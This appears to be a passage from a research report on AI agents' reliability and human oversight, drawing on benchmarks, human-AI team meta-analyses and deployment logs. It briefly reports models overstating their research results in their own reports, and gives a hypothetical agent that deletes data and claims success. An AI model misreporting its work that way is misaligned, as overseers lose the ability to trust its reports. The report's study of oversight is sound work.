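*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), covers a much wider range of occupations. More than 40 language models responded to text-based tasks from the US government's list of tasks in each occupation. People with experience in the job rated each response from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would find the response at least minimally sufficient without edits, which is close to what unattended use would require.

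Based on curves fitted to more than 17,000 ratings, AI models have about a 63 percent chance of giving a minimally sufficient response to a one-hour task, a 52 percent chance of giving one of at least average quality, and a 28 percent chance of giving a superior one. These figures combine old and new models. For tasks of three to four hours, the success rate at the minimal standard rose from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

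Task length mattered little. Making a task ten times longer lowered the chance of success from 60 percent to about 52 percent. On METR's curve for GPT-5, by contrast, a tenfold increase in length lowers the chance from 50 percent to about 13 percent.

A flat curve makes it harder to improve reliability by giving AI shorter tasks. On the combined curve, cutting a one-hour task to ten minutes raises the chance of a usable response only from 63 percent to 69 percent. An employer that needed 95 percent would have to wait for better models or keep someone to check the work, no matter how finely it divided the tasks.

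If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 80 to 95 percent at the minimal standard on most text-based tasks by 2029. Near-perfect results would take several more years. They treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. The dates are for when AI could do the tasks, and the researchers expect adoption to take longer, possibly much longer.

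Newer models also fall short of an employer's ordinary standards. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. This is one small research group's standard and may be stricter than most, but the people who set it would have had to use the results.

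### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, such as architectural drawings, animated videos and computer games. The agent receives the client's brief and files, then produces the finished work alone. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

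In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of freelance projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent. GPT-6 Astra can finish some week-long software tasks, but it falls short of a professional on nearly four in five of the freelance projects.

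Many of the failures in 2025 were ones a client would notice at a glance. Some agents submitted corrupt or empty files, or videos much shorter than requested. Others drew crude shapes where the client needed professional graphics, or produced pictures of a house whose design changed from one view to the next. As agents improve, the remaining failures may be harder to spot, such as a building plan that looks right but has a staircase too narrow to use.

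A score of 41.3 percent means that a client who used the results without checking them would get work below professional standard in nearly six projects out of ten. The score doesn't measure how much work the failed projects still need. A plan with one misplaced door fails just as an empty file does, although an architect could correct the plan in minutes.

### Open-ended research

An agent doing research may have to decide what to try as well as carry out the work. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) by asking two models to invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed, which neither model had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

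The models' reports overstated these results. A company that adopted new methods based on such reports could waste a lot of money, so someone would have to check the experiments. An agent that reported its failures accurately would need much less supervision, even if it usually failed, because people could ignore its work until it claimed a success.

Two newer models came closer but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show how much they could have invented on their own. Such tests become outdated quickly, because once people publish a method, later models may learn it in training.

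*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions, which makes it much less likely that the agents had already seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be strict when judging someone else's answer to their own question. Still, the agents evidently could finish a project without producing research that an expert would accept.

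### From a test to unattended use

An agent that passes a test alone has shown that it can do that kind of task without intervention. Average scores can understate how much an agent can do alone. For example, a firm whose work resembled the two-hour tasks that GPT-5 always completed could give it much longer jobs than its 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes suggests. But the firm would need its own record of results to know in advance which tasks those were.

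Tests also give the agent clearer instructions than most jobs do. In a test version of the checkout bug, the instructions would define a duplicate charge and an automatic check would confirm the repair. The real shop might have only an angry customer's email, with no record of which repeated orders are genuine. The Remote Labor Index uses real briefs, but it leaves out projects that require discussion with the client.

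Mistakes in a test do no damage outside it. METR can run an agent six times and record that it failed twice. A shop that lets the agent refund customers can't discard the two bad runs, because the money has already left its account. A success rate also counts all failures the same. One agent might stop and report that it can't find a bug, while another deletes the order history and says it fixed the bug. Both score zero, but the first wasted only a little of the shop's time. An owner deciding whether to let an agent work alone therefore needs to know what kinds of failures to expect, as well as how often they happen.

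The tests don't cover responsibility for mistakes. METR can correct a score later if it wrongly counts a run as a success, but if the checkout agent releases a faulty repair, customers will expect the shop to return their money, whatever the agent scored. The shop's owner may therefore want someone to approve each release even after the agent has passed every available test.

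## Experiments comparing people, AI, and both together

A shop owner who has someone approve each release assumes that the approval improves the outcome. Tests of agents working alone can't show whether it does. To find out, researchers need to score people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same task.

Suppose the shop has to separate accidental double charges from genuine repeat orders. An employee sorts 60 percent of them correctly, the AI sorts 90 percent, and an employee who sees the AI's suggestions sorts 80 percent. The AI has made the employee much more accurate, which researchers call human augmentation, but the shop would get better results from the AI alone. Researchers call it human-AI synergy when the two together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, and only that result shows that human involvement improves the work.

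### Two reviews of the evidence

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored roughly 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but roughly 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (both measured as Hedges' *g*).

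Teams did worst on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. They scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they scored 0.19 above it. Only 34 results concerned creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person can supply, with routine filling-in that AI does well. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say.

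The outcome depended even more on whether people or the AI did better at the task alone. Teams scored 0.46 above people alone when people were better, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

One experiment in the review shows both patterns. Participants saw each item along with the AI's prediction. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people working with the AI 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people working with the AI 90 percent.

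Given these totals, participants in the hotel task must have turned at least 4 of every 73 correct predictions into wrong answers, and more if they also corrected some of the AI's mistakes. In the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI mistakes, or 63 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is a hypothesis, because tasks where people beat AI may differ in other ways from tasks where they don't. If it is right, people will be least able to judge when to intervene on tasks where AI outperforms them.

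In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published their second review in *AutoAnalysis*, this time limited to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team against people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
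| Team against the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |
| Results that include AI alone | 370 | 171 |

The loss may not have grown since 2024, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (−0.39 to −0.07 in the first review, −0.52 to −0.18 in the second).

The second review has 1,955 results, and fewer than 9 percent of them include the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people added anything to the AI. Experiments that measured AI alone may also differ from the others, for example if researchers tend to include that condition when they expect the AI to do well.

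Results varied widely around this average. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Comparing a team with the better of two solo scores is also slightly unfair to the team. Even if the person, the AI and the team were all equally good, chance would raise one of the solo scores, and the team would be compared with that higher score. With 50 equally noisy scores in each condition, this would put the team about 0.08 behind on average, much less than 0.35.

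AI agents carried out the 2026 review, screening 15,495 records, reading the papers likely to qualify and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They describe their own checks as a sanity check and warn that the agents may have missed studies or copied statistics incorrectly.

In the second review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the shop, for example, the agent could find every pair of matching orders and an employee could decide which customers to refund. The first review found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to establish a benefit. In the second review, the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in ways that made teamwork easier.

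People also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the first review. When participants saw the AI's explanations and later learned the right answers, teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Teams that saw explanations without ever learning the right answers tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn whether earlier answers were right have little basis for doubting the next one. A reviewer at a firm has the same problem if nobody reports back on which approved repairs later failed.

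### Advice and conversation

Some human-AI teams clearly do better than either the person or the AI alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, the people averaged 55.5 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71 percent, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 39 percent.

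Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. That puts the teams at roughly 72 and 80 percent, higher than either partner alone. People improved even when they worked with a model that did worse than the average person.

The participants did more than copy the model's answers, because they also improved on questions the model couldn't solve by itself. With GPT-4o, they went from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29 percent of questions, and from right to wrong on 8.6 percent. With Llama, the figures were 25 and 12.3 percent.

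Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. The participants judged the sentiment of texts or solved logic problems. On average these teams also did better than either partner alone, but on every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement possible from always picking the better of the two answers. On the logic problems, the teams' lead over their better member did not hold up once the analysis accounted for variation in which questions were chosen.

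A programmer's situation is closer to the second experiment if they can only approve or reject a finished repair, and closer to the first if they can question the agent and ask for another approach. The two experiments also used different tasks, people and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference.

The ability to work with AI was partly separate from the ability to answer questions alone. At least 38 percent of the variation in how well people worked with AI could not be predicted from how well they answered alone. People who were better at inferring what information the model had benefited more from working with it, but were no better at solving problems by themselves. A firm's best programmer may therefore not be the best person to review an agent's code.

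### People working with agents

Most of these experiments involve single answers, which take a person a few minutes at most. Fewer involve agents that work for hours, and those seldom separate the person's contribution from the agent's.

In *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) built Deep Cognition, an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. It shows its reasoning as it works, and the user can interrupt it at any time, question a claim or redirect the search. Ye and colleagues chose this design because, they say, most research agents accept a question and return a report 5 to 30 minutes later, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

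On difficult research problems, Deep Cognition scored between 31.8 and 50 points higher than competing systems. The systems also differ in other ways, so this gain combines the effect of human help with any advantage in the agent's design. Users rated it 29.2 percent higher than the strongest competitor for letting them work on specific details of a report, but only 8.8 percent higher for whether the results were worth the effort. Stepping in takes users time, which a score for report quality doesn't measure.

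METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

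The design avoids the main problem with METR's earlier developer experiment, which was that many people refused to work without AI. That experiment followed up on a finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20 percent in the first half of 2025. In a METR survey, 30 to 50 percent of developers reported holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In the new pilot, everyone gets an AI and the same task, so participants can't hold back the tasks they most want help with.

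But the 1.8 figure compares two groups of people who both used AI. It measures how much a better model adds to a person, and would be the same whether or not the person was needed. The pilot also covers only one task, with a result that a computer can measure, which is the kind of work agents do best. A newer model might help less with research in which people disagree about what counts as progress.

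### When people help and when they get in the way

The earlier formula for when a review is worth its cost leaves out the chance that a reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *h* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's accuracy is then

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*,

which is higher than the AI's accuracy only if *r*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table shows two people who each correct 40 percent of the AI's mistakes. One spoils 5 percent of its right answers and the other spoils 0.5 percent.

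| AI alone | Team, if the person spoils 5% | Team, if the person spoils 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 79% | 82% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 92.3% | 96.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 98.9% |

The less careful person improves the results until the AI is right about 89 percent of the time, and the more careful one until it is right about 98.8 percent of the time. Above those levels, each person makes the results worse, even though their own skill hasn't changed. In practice, *r* and *h* would change as the AI improved. The remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot, which would lower *r*, but people might also overrule a reliable AI less often, which would lower *h*.

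A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having if, for example, they introduce ten errors that cost $500 each but stop one that would have cost $1 million.

In the hotel and bird tasks, everything a participant needed was on the screen. At work, people often know things that the AI doesn't, such as the café chain's habit of placing two identical orders. Laboratory results may therefore understate what people contribute in a real job. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Missing context could be one reason, and another could be that the employees' work is harder to check automatically.

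People can also find faults that automatic checks miss. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. All the changes had passed the benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. Maintainers may reject working code for its style, so not all of these changes contained errors. Still, a firm that relied on the tests alone would have released a lot of code that its own programmers would have rejected.

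However, people don't always notice when an AI is handling cases it does poorly on. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those the AI had learned from. Teams of people and AI did no better than the AI alone, even though a human partner should be most useful on such examples.

We can learn little about choosing goals from three-way experiments, because the researchers choose the goal and the scoring before anyone begins. No answer key can show whether a shop's owner is right to care more about keeping the café chain as a customer than about preventing every double charge.

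### How quickly the results go out of date

Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in their 2026 review, and peer review often takes longer than the time between AI model releases. Riedl and Weidmann's paper came out in November 2026, but both of the language models it used date from 2024. Current models would very likely score well above GPT-4o's 71 percent on the same questions. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95 percent, the less careful person in the table would go from adding 8 points to subtracting almost 3.

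How soon that happens depends on the work. Agents have improved so much on the Remote Labor Index that a team which easily beat them all in late 2025 might have a much smaller lead now. In chess, it took well over a decade for human help to become worthless. At Epoch AI, Hong found that even the newest models fall short of the standard for employees, so people still have plenty of room to improve on AI's work there.

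The scores for people working alone are changing too. The forum post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI have become slower without it. It gives the example of a task that took people eight hours in 2024 and would take them 20 hours today. If METR timed people on that task now, an AI that completed it would appear to have a much longer time horizon without having improved. AI would also appear more helpful in experiments on augmentation, because the people working without it would be slower.

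This doesn't affect the comparison between the team and the AI alone, which matters most to a firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers. The firm could have people review a random half of an agent's work, leave the other half unreviewed, and compare how many faults turn up later in each. Nobody would have to work without AI. But the firm would need to repeat the test with each new model, and might need many thousands of cases to see any difference where serious errors are rare.

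## Usage records from deployed AI agents

AI companies log what their customers' agents do, so they already have records of millions of cases of agent use. These logs show how often people approve, interrupt and correct agents in ordinary work. They don't show what would have happened if nobody had stepped in, so they leave open whether people intervene more or less than the work requires.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of logs from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose sessions the researchers could follow from start to finish. The other comes from the company's public API, which thousands of other businesses use to build Claude into their software. In the API logs, the researchers saw only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, and could not reliably link them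 into sessions.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The increase was gradual, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause. Heavy users may also have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious work, and the product was improving.

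After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the change even if no one had become more cautious. If the newcomers doubled the number of turns but took no long ones, the 99.9th percentile would fall to the length that two turns in a thousand used to exceed, although the existing users were working exactly as before. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a better model may finish the same work sooner and several agents working at once can finish a job in less time than one.

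In Anthropic's records of its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the staff intervened less often, but they still did so an average of 3.3 times per session, down from 5.4.

### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

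These trends are consistent because a user can stop a mistake either by refusing a command or by interrupting the agent. A programmer who reviews each command before it runs can refuse a bad one, so rarely needs to interrupt. Once the programmer turns approvals off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent before it finishes. Many users seem to move from being a human in the loop to being a human on the loop, and Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that these users are still watching. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction regardless of who was supervising.

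A low interruption rate per turn can still make an interruption likely over a whole session. If every turn has the same chance of an interruption, a rate of 9 percent per turn gives a 20-turn session an 85 percent chance of at least one. At the newcomers' rate of 5 percent, the chance is 64 percent.

The effect of experience may be smaller than these figures suggest. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February must have averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start.

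### What the stops and interruptions were about

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. To find out why turns ended, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions into groups. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
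|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or give it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
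| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Of the agent's stops, 48 percent were about what the user wanted, either because there was a choice between approaches or because the request was vague. This supports the argument that people have goals they haven't written down, though the agent might have chosen just as well without an answer. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

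Another 23 percent of the stops were for access or approval. Someone had decided what the agent could reach and what it could do without permission, so changing the settings could remove many of these stops without improving the model. The interruptions in the table are the best evidence that people were contributing something, because about a third of them supplied facts or corrections that the agent lacked. At least 14 percent of interruptions had little to do with mistakes, since the users had what they needed or wanted to do the next part themselves.

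### Tool calls across thousands of businesses

Anthropic had Claude assess almost a million randomly chosen tool calls from its public API. About 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73 percent, a human appeared to be involved in some way. Claude judged only 0.8 percent of the actions to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

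Some of the other 27 percent of tool calls may also have had human oversight, because a business may have staff who read an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. Claude's classifications likely also contain errors in the opposite direction. When the researchers checked them, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that screens users' messages handles plenty of human writing without anyone directing it. The true share of unattended work could therefore be above or below 27 percent.

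Percentages of actions can also give a false impression of whole tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one in 100 actions. In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, so some agents take many and others take none.

People were involved in 87 percent of the tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 percent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The share may be lower for complex tasks because approving each step of a long task is tedious, and because the people who assign such tasks may be experienced users who have already stopped approving individual steps. For complex work, this share is a poor measure of how much people contribute, because one correction to the plan may matter more than 50 approvals.

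Claude also scored each kind of action from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications, as the agent that repairs the shop's checkout page does, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records was riskier (4.4) and less autonomous (3.2). Routine checks of whether computer systems were working (8.0 for autonomy, 1.1 for risk) and sending meeting reminders (7.6 for autonomy, 1.7 for risk) were among the most autonomous actions.

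These examples are consistent with people supervising less when errors have minor consequences, but Anthropic picked them from the extremes, so they can't establish a general pattern. A few also contradict it. For example, agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

All these classifications depend on Claude's judgement, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking it against the underlying conversations. The logs mix real work with tests, which probably account for several of the riskiest groups. They cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Counting tool calls also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. An agent that edits files 200 times counts 100 times as much as one that sends two messages, even if the messages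 matter more.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy a model could handle and the autonomy people give it. The main evidence is the improvement among Anthropic's staff and the gradual increase in long turns, which suggests that users were catching up with what existing models could already do. Anthropic also notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of nearly five hours in METR's test, while the 99.9th percentile of turns was about 42 minutes. It warns against comparing the two figures directly, because turn length measures the agent's own running time.

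The size of the overhang depends on how reliable the agent has to be. On Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about four minutes. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a four-minute task in about 50 seconds, which is close to the length of the median turn. The match is partly a coincidence, since many turns are short only because the request was small. But a user who needs 99 percent reliability may have had little more autonomy to grant.

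People sometimes give agents tasks that the agents can't complete alone. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) examined a sample of individual users of Codex, its coding agent. By May 2026, about 70 percent had given Codex at least one task that a language model estimated would take a person over an hour, and about 26 percent had given it at least one estimated at over eight hours. Even at OpenAI, as late as October, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, so many of the longer requests probably needed human help. Users may have expected this and been happy to correct a partial result, so the length of a task doesn't show how much autonomy they intended to give the agent.

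### Researchers at OpenAI

The staff of companies that build AI agents should be the people most able to leave them unsupervised. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. By October, the ratio was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

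Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as three additional researchers. Running time includes dead ends and repeated attempts, and a faster agent would log fewer hours for the same result.

The ratio is more useful as an upper limit on supervision. At 5.7 hours of agent work for each hour of human work, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents could spend about ten and a half minutes on each hour of agent work, down from about 19 minutes in mid-August. Researchers also have other work to do, and more than two-thirds of them now have at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. They can't be following every step, so they must rely on results, summaries or the agents' requests for help.

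People still step in often, including in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report. An automated classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out may make the agents look better than they are, because outcomes are hardest to judge in open-ended research, where agents tend to do worst.

In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the increase. Researchers who had learned which tasks an agent can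 finish would get a higher success rate from the same model.

The rates vary widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unassisted on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says agents failed at the second kind of task 75 percent of the time, which is too harsh because the 75 percent also includes work that an agent completed after a person helped.

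Even 79 percent is far too low for unattended monitoring if a missed fault could waste days of expensive computing. A company might let an agent send alerts on its own long before it stopped having people check the runs.

Spending on agents has grown much faster than their success rates. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay. The median researcher's usage rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October, and the 90th percentile rose from about $7,000 to $23,000. Some of the increase may come from more expensive models or from changes in how the agents work. People may also run several agents on the same problem, which costs more and still requires someone to choose the best answer.

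OpenAI asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. This suggests that the agents are extremely valuable, but that the median respondent would rather lose them than lose half their colleagues. Respondents evidently did not think AI had reached what Cotra calls parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the people.

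People seem to contribute most to choosing what to do. In September, high-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output, although a plan is naturally much shorter than the code that carries it out. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

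Agents have also taken over help that people used to give each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Counting interventions would not measure this change, because the colleagues who used to answer questions were not supervising agents.

### What it means for Claude to lead

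Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

According to The Rundown AI, an AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Similarly, the programmer reviews the finished change to the checkout page before releasing it. The 26 percent therefore measures how much work people delegate in large pieces, and none of that work has to be fully autonomous.

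The estimate isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46 percent, which is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work and the agents finished half of that alone, the success rate would be 50 percent, but the agents would have done only 5 percent of the total by themselves. Conversely, Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's work while needing a correction on every task.

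### Shorter horizons at work than in tests

Naam compared horizons in tests with those in the companies' own records. Using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Naam estimated that the best models would have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours in METR's tests on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's horizon on its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam instead used index scores for the models that the companies' figures describe, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

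OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. For the table, each rate is assigned to the geometric midpoint of its range of task lengths, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and the curve METR uses to estimate time horizons is fitted to these points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
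| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than in METR's tests, but the 80 percent horizon barely changed. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But the estimates of the 80 percent horizon are very rough, because they come from drawing a curve through two points and extending it to tasks much shorter than those at either point.

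Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison. Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from index scores, not from METR's test runs, so an error in the conversion would change the ratios. The comparison at the 50 percent level doesn't need the index, because METR's tests put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's figures. Some of OpenAI's researchers were probably using weaker models, since the company had restricted where Astra could run, but the weaker models would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap.

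Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case data from those two companies would be a poor guide to how fast the leading company is progressing. Anthropic has not published comparable data. But such a lead would not explain why OpenAI's models have so much shorter horizons when used at OpenAI than in tests.

Critics also suggest that some of the tasks were impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use deleted data. On a curve as steep as the one METR found for GPT-5, the 80 percent horizon shrinks by a factor of 5.7 if 15 percent of tasks are impossible. If just under 19 percent are impossible, it shrinks by a factor of 33, enough to account for Naam's whole ratio for OpenAI. At 20 percent there is no 80 percent horizon, because even a perfect agent can't succeed more than four times in five.

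This objection is much weaker at the 50 percent level, where the horizon falls by less than half if 19 percent of the tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could explain the 18-fold gap only if they made up about 45 percent of the total. OpenAI's researchers seem unlikely to misjudge their requests that badly, so most of this gap must have another cause, such as unclear instructions or missing context.

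In METR's tests nobody can intervene, so an agent that makes an early mistake has time to notice and fix it. At OpenAI, a researcher who sees the same mistake may correct it straight away, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success. Time horizons measured on real work therefore depend on people's patience as well as the agent's ability. They are still more useful than test results to a firm with similar work, but they may underestimate what the agent would achieve if left alone.

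### Other businesses

There is much less evidence about companies that use agents but don't build them. Anthropic's study cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, *Measuring Agents in Production*, which found that agents in real use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Simple agents suit a firm that can't yet measure reliability, because a short, fixed procedure has fewer ways to go wrong and is easier to check. The survey is a year old, so the firms it covers were using much weaker models.

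Use has since spread beyond programmers. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users who were not software developers rose 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold within organisations, from a small base. Over a quarter of the work that OpenAI's own staff in business roles did with Codex was engineering or coding.

This could weaken human checking without anyone deciding to remove it. An accountant who asks an agent for a script to reconcile two ledgers can see whether the totals look right, but may not be able to read the code. The logs would still show a human in the loop because the accountant reviews the result, but a programmer would catch more errors with the same amount of effort.

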